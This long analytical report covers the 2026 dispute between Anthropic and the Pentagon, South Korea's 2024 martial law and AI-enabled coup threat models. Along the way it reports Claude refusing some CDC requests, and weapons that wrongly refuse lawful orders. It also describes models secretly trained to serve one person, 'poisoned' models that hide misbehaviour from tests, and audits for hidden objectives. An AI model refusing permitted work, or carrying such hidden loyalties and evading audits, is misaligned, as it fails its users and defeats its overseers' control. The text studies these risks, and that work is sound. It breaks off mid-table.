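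In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing the use of Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

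Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers considered a danger to national security, which lets the department exclude them. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, as a company essential to national security, to provide Claude without the limits.

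Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose this ban. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

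### Whether Anthropic could have interfered

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned in the memo justifying the designation that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that this was impossible, which the government did not rebut. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot reach it, shut it down or read what the military types into it. Updating it means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test first.

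| Source of power | SpaceX over Starlink in Ukraine | Anthropic over Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Can block an area or a single terminal | None after deployment |
| Updates | Controls the software of the whole network | Supplies new models, which the Pentagon tests before use |
| Terms of use | Set partly by the US government since 2023 | Two prohibited uses, with no technical means of enforcing them |
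| Trained behaviour | Does not apply | The model might refuse a task |

The government then changed its argument, saying its real concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by training it to misbehave in ways that tests would miss. This is harder to rule out, but the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so its argument depended on distrust of Anthropic.

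Two incidents added to the distrust. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it.

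Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it would be unworkable in a missile attack, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, not open disagreements about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

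The government's conduct weakened its case. Michael, who was running the negotiations, finished his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and the department's rules required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary instead. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

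The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), ruling against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that the Act can apply without a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the judges asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The judges cited restrictions built into Claude that had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and doubt about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current operation. They rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded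 Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes' different wording and the appeal judges' greater deference on national security. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

The majority has a point, because a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. But its reading covers many ordinary companies. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable would now count as a risk. The reading also does not fit the facts neatly, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two contractual limits the department wanted to remove, and the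 refusals at the health agency came from a different version of Claude.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate orders. Lin's final judgment vacated the designation in the California case, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) note, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The appeal ruling keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

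A victory for Anthropic might come too late to matter much commercially. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

### What the other companies signed

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the Pentagon to use its AI for all lawful purposes, but not for domestic mass surveillance or to independently direct autonomous weapons. These limits rest largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, so the limit on weapons could loosen if the policy did. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards "safety theater".

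OpenAI replied to such criticism by pointing to its technical arrangements. It runs its models in the cloud, controls its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI has more practical power to stop a particular use than Anthropic had, even though OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon more of what it asked for. This is because a filter can block a request directly, whereas a supplier relying on a contract clause cannot act on a breach it cannot see.

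Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days earlier. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so one Musk-controlled company now provides both satellite links and AI models to armed forces.

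### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that it is democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut off money, whereas nobody elected Amodei or Musk. A company also knows less than the commander about a particular operation, since much of the information is secret. Its limits may be unclear in borderline cases, such as whether a Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as lethal autonomous warfare when it fires at what might be a piloted aircraft. If a dozen suppliers each had their own answer, a commander would need to consult a dozen contracts before using a system that combined their products. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the government, describes the problem as uncertainty and argues that a company may decline the military's business,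 but should not sell it something essential and then reserve control over lawful uses.

Starlink is good evidence for this view. If Reuters is right, one businessman's judgement about escalation helped to spoil an attack by the Ukrainian army, which was defending its own country, and Ukrainians had no way to appeal.

Anthropic does not need to know anything about military operations to make its argument about reliability, just as an engineer can say that a bridge will hold ten tonnes without claiming authority over the road. The programmers in Sparrow's argument escape blame by warning the buyer of their system's limits. Anthropic went further and declined to sell its system for a use it thought would fail. The department may disagree after running its own tests, but it should want suppliers to tell it about such doubts, and the penalties of 2026 give the next supplier a reason to keep quiet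 about them.

The surveillance argument is different because Claude might do this work too well. American agencies can already buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. The volume of this data used to give people some protection, since nobody had enough analysts to go through it all. An AI model could combine it into a file on every citizen without clearly breaking a law written for human analysts. A promise to keep to "all lawful uses" is therefore weak, particularly because the executive branch's own lawyers would be the first to decide what is lawful, and would do so in secret.

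On this evidence, the government is right that a supplier should not decide in the middle of an operation which lawful orders its customer may carry out. But Anthropic had almost no means of doing that and had offered to leave. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, told its other contractors to stop using Claude in military systems and bought from another supplier. It had a fair case for the "any lawful use" clause, but a much weaker one for trying to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

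Anthropic's position also has a weakness in that a limit based on one company's moral views lasts only as long as the company holds those views and keeps the contract. The Pentagon took less than a year to replace Claude.

### Reducing the dependence

Buying from several suppliers is the usual remedy. If each of two interchangeable networks has a 10% chance of failing its user in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1%. Independence is hard to achieve, since two AI models may run in the same company's cloud, and one government can pressure every firm in its territory. Switching also has to be quick, so military units would need terminals for both networks, or software they had already tested with both models, before the first supplier withdrew.

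The same arithmetic makes suppliers' refusals less effective as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose each AI company independently has an 80% chance of refusing some abusive but arguably lawful use. A government with one possible supplier has a 20% chance that it agrees. With five, the chance that at least one agrees is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Competition therefore shifts power from suppliers to the buyer. Having several suppliers would hinder a coup only if the plotters needed all of them at once.

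If a government holds its own copy of a model, the supplier can't switch it off. The Pentagon more or less had this with Claude Gov, as it would with an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A copy gradually falls behind newer models, and it keeps whatever behaviour its developer trained into it unless the buyer also has the right and the skill to retrain it. The supplier also loses the ability to stop an abuse. A copy of the software would not be enough to replace Starlink, because it is no use to an army without thousands of satellites. A state would also have to own the satellites, or at least have a binding right to their capacity.

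Rights to repair spread control more widely by giving it to mechanics and the units they serve. Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract, so they can insist then on manuals, diagnostic tools and permission to make spare parts. Manufacturers object that this gives away designs they paid to develop, and that bad repairs can be dangerous. These are reasons to pay a fair price for the data and to certify the people who use it. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is permission to inspect and retrain it. The Pentagon could then remove refusals it does not want without asking the developer, including refusals that protect people.

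None of these three remedies settles which uses should be off limits, but legislatures can, and some bills in Congress are meant to. A statute on bulk surveillance would bind every supplier and every defence secretary, so the government could not get around it by changing vendors, and a company would no longer have to choose between its principles and its largest customer. It would also move these decisions from executives and companies to a body that debates in public. But legislatures are slow, and a rule about classified systems needs inspectors who can see the logs and courts willing to hear the cases. The D.C. Circuit's deference suggests judges may not enforce a vague statute very strictly against the Pentagon.

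Ukraine cannot use this last remedy against SpaceX, because the laws that bind the company are American. A foreign customer can at least require in its contract that the supplier give notice before any restriction and continue coverage until any operation already under way has ended. It would still need a second network in case the company or the US government broke the agreement.

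## South Korea's martial law and the automation of enforcement

Rulers have usually had more to fear from refusals by their own soldiers and police than from a supplier's refusal to let them misuse its software. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to stop parliament from voting against it. Some officers stalled, parliament voted, and martial law ended after about six hours. Courts have since established in some detail which orders were given and where they were held up. This makes the case a good test of what a country might lose by giving the work of soldiers and police to machines, and of proposals to build machines that would also refuse.

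### The night of 3 December

Yoon, a conservative, faced a National Assembly whose opposition majority was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. The trial court found that on 1 December he decided to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary, according to a translated summary of its judgment in The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*.

South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. That night, at least 151 of the 300 members had to reach the chamber and vote to lift it.

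Most of the times below come from *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), an account by a professor at Seoul National University. The description of the phone call comes from a brigade commander's testimony, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
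| 22:46 | Special forces ask to fly helicopters across Seoul, and the officer controlling the airspace refuses |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 00:50–01:00 | The special forces commander phones the brigade commander and says the president wants the lawmakers dragged out |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| About 04:30 | The cabinet lifts it |

About 300 police officers stood at the Assembly's entrances. They let lawmakers in briefly after protests, then sealed the grounds again, according to Newsday. Some members climbed over the wall. All 190 who reached the chamber, including some from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law.

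The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, and others to "break down the doors" and drag out the people inside (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, 2025). The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, denied that anyone had meant lawmakers. He claimed to have told commanders to bring out *yowon* (personnel), which sounds similar to *uiwon* (lawmakers), according to The Korea Times (2025). Kim also read out a list of 14 people to arrest, and the arrest teams understood that they should start with the Assembly's speaker, the opposition leader and the leader of Yoon's own party.

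### Officers who stalled

Won describes several people who slowed or resisted these orders.

| Person | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, airspace control | Let the helicopters cross Seoul | Refused three times |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Bring out the lawmakers | Told his troops to wait outside the island where the Assembly stands |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that this was illegal |
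| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, lawyer for the Army's 1st Corps | Set up a joint command room with the police | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Help with the arrests | Did not help |

Few of these people openly defied anybody. The airspace officer refused clearance because the pilots would not clearly explain the purpose of the flight, as he might have done on any other night. He did not rule on whether martial law was constitutional. Won estimates that his refusal delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Had they arrived at 23:00, the troops would have had about two hours before the vote instead of 82 minutes. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough, but lawmakers were still arriving during those 40 minutes.

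Orders also weakened as they passed down the chain of command. Kwak passed the minister's demands to his field commanders while telling them he was at his "wit's end", according to The Korea Times (2024). The soldiers avoided violence when they met protesters, and Yoon himself had ordered them not to carry live ammunition. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively, but did not assess how much each had contributed.

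It is not always clear who refused. One special prosecutor decided that Colonel Cho's response had been passive or amounted to refusal, and did not charge him. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second special prosecutor indicted him in August 2026 for taking part in the insurrection. Cho had sent units towards the Assembly with batons and had not ordered them to withdraw when he was told to remove lawmakers. His lawyers say he thought the operation was a counter-terrorism drill and deliberately held the troops back. Both accounts may be largely right, because Cho could have obeyed his first order that night and then stalled when told to remove lawmakers.

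Another part of Yoon's plan met less resistance. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the Seoul High Court sentenced him to 23 years on 4 December 2026, ruling that he had sent drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law. This is hard to reconcile with the trial court's view that he chose force only on 1 December. In any case, the drone operation was carried out. A secret operation abroad involves fewer people than an occupation of parliament, and none of them has to push past a crowd of fellow citizens.

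### What the courts expected of subordinates

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, 122 days after he declared martial law. On 19 February 2026 the trial court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026), the verdict on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, and a separate seven-year sentence, mainly for obstructing his arrest, is already final.

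The trial court held that declaring martial law, even for bad reasons, is not in itself an insurrection. It becomes one when the president uses it to paralyse the Assembly, because even valid martial law leaves the Assembly's powers intact.

The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, was sentenced to 12 years. He sealed the gates but says he decided not to carry out the order to arrest lawmakers. His lawyers argued that a non-lawyer could not recognise the declaration as plainly unconstitutional in three hours, because the Constitutional Court had needed months (The Asia Business Daily). The court answered that he had clearly known his orders were unlawful, according to Newswav's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*.

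The trial court was more sympathetic to Mok Hyun-tae, who ran security at the Assembly. It accepted that he would have found it hard to judge the orders in such a rush, but sentenced him to three years in prison because he kept restricting access after seeing the troops and hearing the protests. It acquitted two other men for lack of evidence that they shared the plan's purpose. In November 2026 the Supreme Court likewise found that prosecutors had not proved the intent of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and overturned his conviction for helping Yoon to impose martial law, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*.

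### When security forces change sides

The best-known evidence on whether such refusals matter elsewhere comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when large numbers of the security forces stopped obeying the government. Chenoweth and Stephan think this happens more often in nonviolent campaigns because they draw bigger and more varied crowds, so a soldier is more likely to have a friend or relative among the protesters.

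The correlation does not show how much the defections themselves achieved, since some soldiers defect because a campaign is already succeeding. Nonviolent campaigns have also done worse since the period the book covers. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded. South Korea also fits the data poorly. Its crisis lasted hours instead of months, its officers mostly stalled rather than changing sides, and the protesters were defending an elected parliament that could end the emergency by voting.

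A government can also replace those who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities arrested him, and his army went in under other officers. Nine years earlier, in the South Korean city of Gwangju, paratroopers obeyed their orders, and well over a hundred civilians died. Human conscience is an unreliable safeguard, and a machine that refused consistently would be a more reliable one.

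### What police have automated

Police forces have automated surveillance and paperwork much more than the use of force. A speed camera can measure a car's speed, read the number plate and start the process of fining the owner. London's police use live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watch list, but officers decide whether to stop anyone. Some American police forces send drones to emergencies ahead of officers and use language models to draft reports from body-camera recordings.

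China's police have gone further in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines personal data and flags people as suspicious. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Software produced the list, but police still had to fetch these people and guards had to hold them.

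Using physical force still requires people nearly everywhere. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman using a robot that carried explosives, but officers steered it by remote control. No robot on the market can reliably search a building, restrain a struggling person without injuring them and take them to a cell. Dragging lawmakers out of a crowded chamber would be even harder. But an armed machine might be able to frighten people away from a building long before any machine could make an arrest, because that takes less skill.

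Automation can also remove a chance to refuse without replacing any soldiers. In Seoul, commanders asked the intelligence service and the police to help find the 14 people on the list, but Hong and the police chief did not help. If the commanders had been able to look up the locations themselves, they would not have needed either man's consent. A democracy could address this now, for example by requiring court approval for such searches.

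### A ruler who needs nobody

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes this thought to its limit. Its central argument runs as follows:

1. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them, officials have to run the state and workers have to keep the economy going.
2. These people can refuse. Coups are rare in established democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be.
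3. Sufficiently advanced AI, including robots, could do the work of all these people.
4. Such machines could be loyal to one person, who would not have to persuade anybody.
5. A very small group, or a single person, could therefore seize power, even in an established democracy.

The loyalty could be open, if a head of state insists as commander-in-chief that military machines put his or her orders first. It could also be secret, if someone at an AI company trains a model to serve that person while appearing to serve its users. Forethought adds a third danger, that a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

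| Premise | Does it depend on AI not yet deployed? |
|---|---|
| Rulers need many people's cooperation | No. Yoon needed it in 2024. |
| Machines can replace soldiers, police and officials | Yes. Most ground robots in Ukraine still have a person steering them. |
| The machines can be loyal to one person | Partly. Simple software already obeys whoever controls it, but a secret loyalty that survived expert testing would need more advanced AI. |
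| Governments will deploy enough of them without good safeguards | Yes. This is also a prediction about politics. |
| Nobody else could stop them | Yes. It depends on what other forces have by then. |

Forethought says that all three dangers require AI much more capable than that of April 2025, and that such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Software has advanced faster than robots. AI agents have already carried out cyberattacks that nobody ordered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over which California is suing OpenAI.

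A coup could be carried out with only part of an army automated. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces did not intervene. Yoon's attempt involved hundreds of soldiers and police at the Assembly, and Ukraine already has far more ground robots than that. However, today's robots cannot do the same job without willing operators.

Rulers can also select loyal people. Prosecutors allege that Yoon's counterintelligence chief kept generals who opposed martial law from being promoted, according to Financial News (2026). If so, the selection worked only near the top. The commanders passed the orders on, but the colonels and soldiers below them stalled. Machines that obey the ruler would matter most at these lower levels, where no ruler can vet everyone.

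Machines still need people to charge, repair and reload them, and the losses of Ukraine's ground robots show how quickly a robot force would shrink without this work. Maintainers could go on strike, and they might see suspicious preparations in time to warn others. But a strike takes days or weeks to wear down machines that left their depot in working order, and the crisis in Seoul lasted six hours. So maintainers are a better safeguard against a usurper who tries to stay in power than against the first night of a takeover. Forethought expects AI eventually to do the maintenance as well, but that would require something like the self-expanding industry that Binder describes, which is a much stronger assumption than a few hundred capable robots.

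Replacing officers with copies of one model also changes the chance that someone refuses an unlawful order, and could make a whole army's conduct depend on that model's design. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of blocking it. The chance that at least one blocks it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If 20 copies of a model with the same 10% chance replace them and all reason in the same way, the chance is only 10%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent and 88% is too high. But if the model's developers train it well enough to recognise and block the order 99% of the time, the copies are safer than the officers.

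### Would law-following machines have refused?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. They should refuse illegal orders and refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Older proposals had programmers translate a few rules into code, whereas current models can read statutes and court rulings directly and could consult a lawyer in hard cases. In government, the threat of lawsuits is a weak substitute for building in these limits, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials.

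In Seoul, a law-following machine would have had to answer several legal questions, some much harder than others.

The Constitutional Court found that no emergency justified the declaration of martial law, but only after 122 days. A machine that deferred to the president until a court ruled would have obeyed Yoon all night. The formal requirements were easier to check. Yoon had not obtained the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers, and he had not notified the Assembly without delay. A machine that required a signed declaration would not have acted. But it would also have needed to be able to recognise a forgery, since courts later convicted Yoon of falsifying the document after the event.

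The martial law decree banned the National Assembly's activities and threatened violators with punishment, and the police chief relied on it to block the gates. A machine that treated every official decree as binding would have enforced it. To avoid this, the machine would have to refuse to enforce a decree that conflicted with the constitution, even when its commanders disagreed.

The order to remove lawmakers was clearly unlawful, because no martial law, valid or invalid, can stop the Assembly from voting. A machine could therefore have refused it without deciding whether the emergency was real. Flying to the island or keeping order at a gate, by contrast, can be legal. The trial court found that the defence minister had described the missions to commanders only in hints. A machine given those tasks one at a time, with a terrorism drill as the cover story, might have had no reason to refuse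 any of them until lawmakers tried to get past it.

Somebody would have had to tell the machine who those people were and why they were there. The president and the defence minister were giving the orders. Prosecutors have charged the ministry's head of legal affairs with neglecting his duty, saying he gave the minister no advice. The courts had no case before them. News reports and pleas from the crowd would have been accurate, but a machine that obeyed whatever it read online would be easy to fool. The speaker of the Assembly knew what was happening and had the legal standing to say so, but, like anyone else, could reach the troops only by shouting or appearing on television.

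Blycha and colleagues propose an infrastructure that could provide such a channel. It would register every AI agent to a legally responsible person and check each act against the laws and court decisions in force at that moment. Its effect in Seoul would have depended on who could enter law into the system. If only the executive could, the machines would have received the martial law decree at once, with nothing to contradict it. If the Assembly could enter its own resolutions, the machines would have received its vote to end martial law at 01:02.

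Machines that followed the Assembly's vote over the president's orders would have been valuable, because the danger did not end with the vote. The Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other* reports that one operations officer testified to receiving an order at around 2 a.m. to check how many more troops were available. ICONnect notes that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law. He could not have done so with such machines.

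But the channel would have been useless before 01:02, and machines could have prevented the vote by blocking the doors. For those two and a half hours, the machines would have needed a built-in rule, such as never to enter the Assembly or keep its members out without the speaker's consent. A short list of such prohibitions is easier for a machine to follow, and for outsiders to test, than a general duty to follow the law. The list would have gaps, and a plotter would look for them, but it would have covered the most important order in Seoul.

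The value of law-following AI also depends on the quality of the law. Where a government can legally intern a minority or ban the opposition, machines that follow the law will help it do so, and more consistently than officers who sometimes choose not to enforce such laws.

### Audits and several suppliers

A rule offers no protection if the model has only learned to appear to follow it. In an *alignment audit*, investigators look for hidden objectives in a model. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's internal workings, training data and, ideally, the code and records from its development. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered it.

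*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams investigated a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. This supports Forethought's case for deep access. But the hidden objective was fairly harmless, and no more capable AI had helped the model conceal it. If one company is far ahead of everyone else, its auditors may lack tools good enough to check its models. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence when the developer is more advanced.

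The audit also has to start early. Forethought worries that secretly loyal models inside a company could help train their successors and pass the loyalty on before any army places an order. An inspection at purchase would then examine only the last of these models.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one of them has planted a secret loyalty in its machines. The army would still have the other suppliers' machines, and each company's models could help to check the others'. Two suppliers would offer little protection if the compromised one had provided half the force, since a coup can need only a few battalions. Using several suppliers also does nothing about open loyalty, because a president who can lawfully command every machine can use them all, whoever built them. And it makes a single company's refusal less effective, as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude showed.

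### Who could have said no

To address open loyalty, Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require approval from more than one, and judges could have a veto.

The Korean evidence suggests that it matters a great deal which officials must give approval. The president, the defence minister, the heads of three military commands and the national police chief all took part, at least to some extent, so a rule requiring all six to sign might well have been satisfied. President Yoon could appoint and dismiss the other five, and had reason to expect their cooperation. To act as a check on him, the approval would have to come from someone he could not remove, such as the Assembly's speaker or a judge.

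The word "enough" is also hard to define. A few hundred armed machines outside a parliament might be plenty, but an army fighting along a long front may need one headquarters to direct many thousands. A limit based only on numbers would either cripple the army or leave the parliament unprotected. A limit based on place and purpose would work better. Commanders could control large forces at the border, but the same machines would not operate in the capital without outside approval. Technicians would have to build this limit into the machines beforehand and make sure the person it restrains could not change it.

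### The cost of a weapon that refuses

Armed forces have good reasons to dislike automated enforcement. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone above the Vietnamese village of My Lai in 1968, where American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed several times to protect villagers and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. Probasco and Jang ask how far a machine should intervene in such a case. It is a *tool* if it only relays pictures, a *coach* if it gives soldiers warnings they can ignore, and an *enforcer* if they cannot ignore it. A coach might not have stopped the massacre, but an enforcer prevents soldiers from acting on their own judgement, which may be right.

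A law-following weapon is milder than their most extreme enforcer because it only declines to act and doesn't threaten anybody, but it can still get people killed. Suppose an army gives its machines 10,000 lawful orders a day and they wrongly refuse one in 1,000. Ten lawful orders then fail every day, perhaps including one to defend a unit under attack, while an order to attack parliament may come once in decades or never. Commanders would see wrongful refusals every day and almost never see a machine refuse an unlawful order, so they would press for a way to switch the refusals off. An enemy would also have an incentive to provoke wrongful refusals, for example by faking a court order or disguising soldiers as civilians.

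An override would let commanders overrule a system's refusals, but a president plotting a coup could use it too. Separate rules for combat abroad and for domestic use would help. In battle abroad, a senior officer could overrule most refusals at once and answer for the decision afterwards, as commanders do now. At home, an institution outside the executive would control any override for use against a parliament, a court or a crowd of protesters. This rule would cause some delay in using automated systems if terrorists really did seize the Assembly. The delay seems acceptable because police officers could still respond at once, and their superiors would have to persuade them that the terrorists were real.

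## Who can launch nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons are already designed to block unauthorized use. A bomb stays locked until someone enters the right code, and a missile officer cannot launch a missile alone. Nuclear launch has stricter rules on human authority than any other military function. But the rules mainly restrain people below the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

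### From the president to the launch crews

The president may ask military advisers for their views, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). An order to launch missiles from silos goes roughly like this:

1. **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars later pick up the missiles themselves. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior commanders. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten of them to decide. A president who wants to strike first skips this step and has no such deadline.
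2. **Choice.** A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase, known as the "football", that contains prepared attack options.
3. **Identification.** Officers at the Pentagon's command centre challenge the caller with a code, and the president answers from a card known as the "biscuit".
4. **Message.** The command centre sends the forces a short encrypted order with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that the crews need.
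5. **Authentication.** In an underground control centre, two officers check the message against codes from a locked safe.
6. **Launch.** They unlock the missiles with a code from the message and turn their keys at the same moment. The missiles fly once two separate control centres have done this.

Missiles in silos could launch about five minutes after the president's order. Missiles on submarines would take longer, perhaps 15 minutes. Submarine crews also need the message carrying the order, because it contains the combination to a safe that holds a launch key.

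| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication codes | An order from an impostor | A reckless order from the real president |
| Coded locks | Use of a weapon by thieves or by a crew without orders | Use by anyone who has the code |
| Two-person rule | Sabotage or theft by one insider | A conspiracy of two |
| Launch votes | A launch by one rogue crew | A launch that most crews oppose |

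The coded locks, called *permissive action links*, date from the early 1960s, when the United States kept many nuclear weapons under light guard at allied bases in Europe. The locks sit inside the weapon, where they are hard to bypass, and some versions disable it after too many wrong codes. The *two-person rule* applies whenever anyone handles a weapon. Each person must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

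Five control centres, each with a crew of two, share a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two centres can launch them. An unauthorised launch would therefore need at least four officers and the codes. If one officer in 1,000 were willing to take part, and each decided independently, the chance that all four officers in two particular crews were willing would be one in a trillion. These odds do not apply to a valid order, because every crew sees the same correct codes and has trained to respond in the same way. If three crews refused a valid order, the other two could still launch the missiles.

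In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. His question had no good answer, because the codes confirm only who gave an order. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that crews must carry out all legal launch orders. But a crew that sees only a coded message has little basis for judging whether the order is legal. By contrast, the South Korean officer who delayed President Yoon's helicopters in 2024 could ask what the flight was for.

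### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union feared an attack that would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". The system entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers who described it after the Cold War, especially Valery Yarynich, who had worked on it.

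| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
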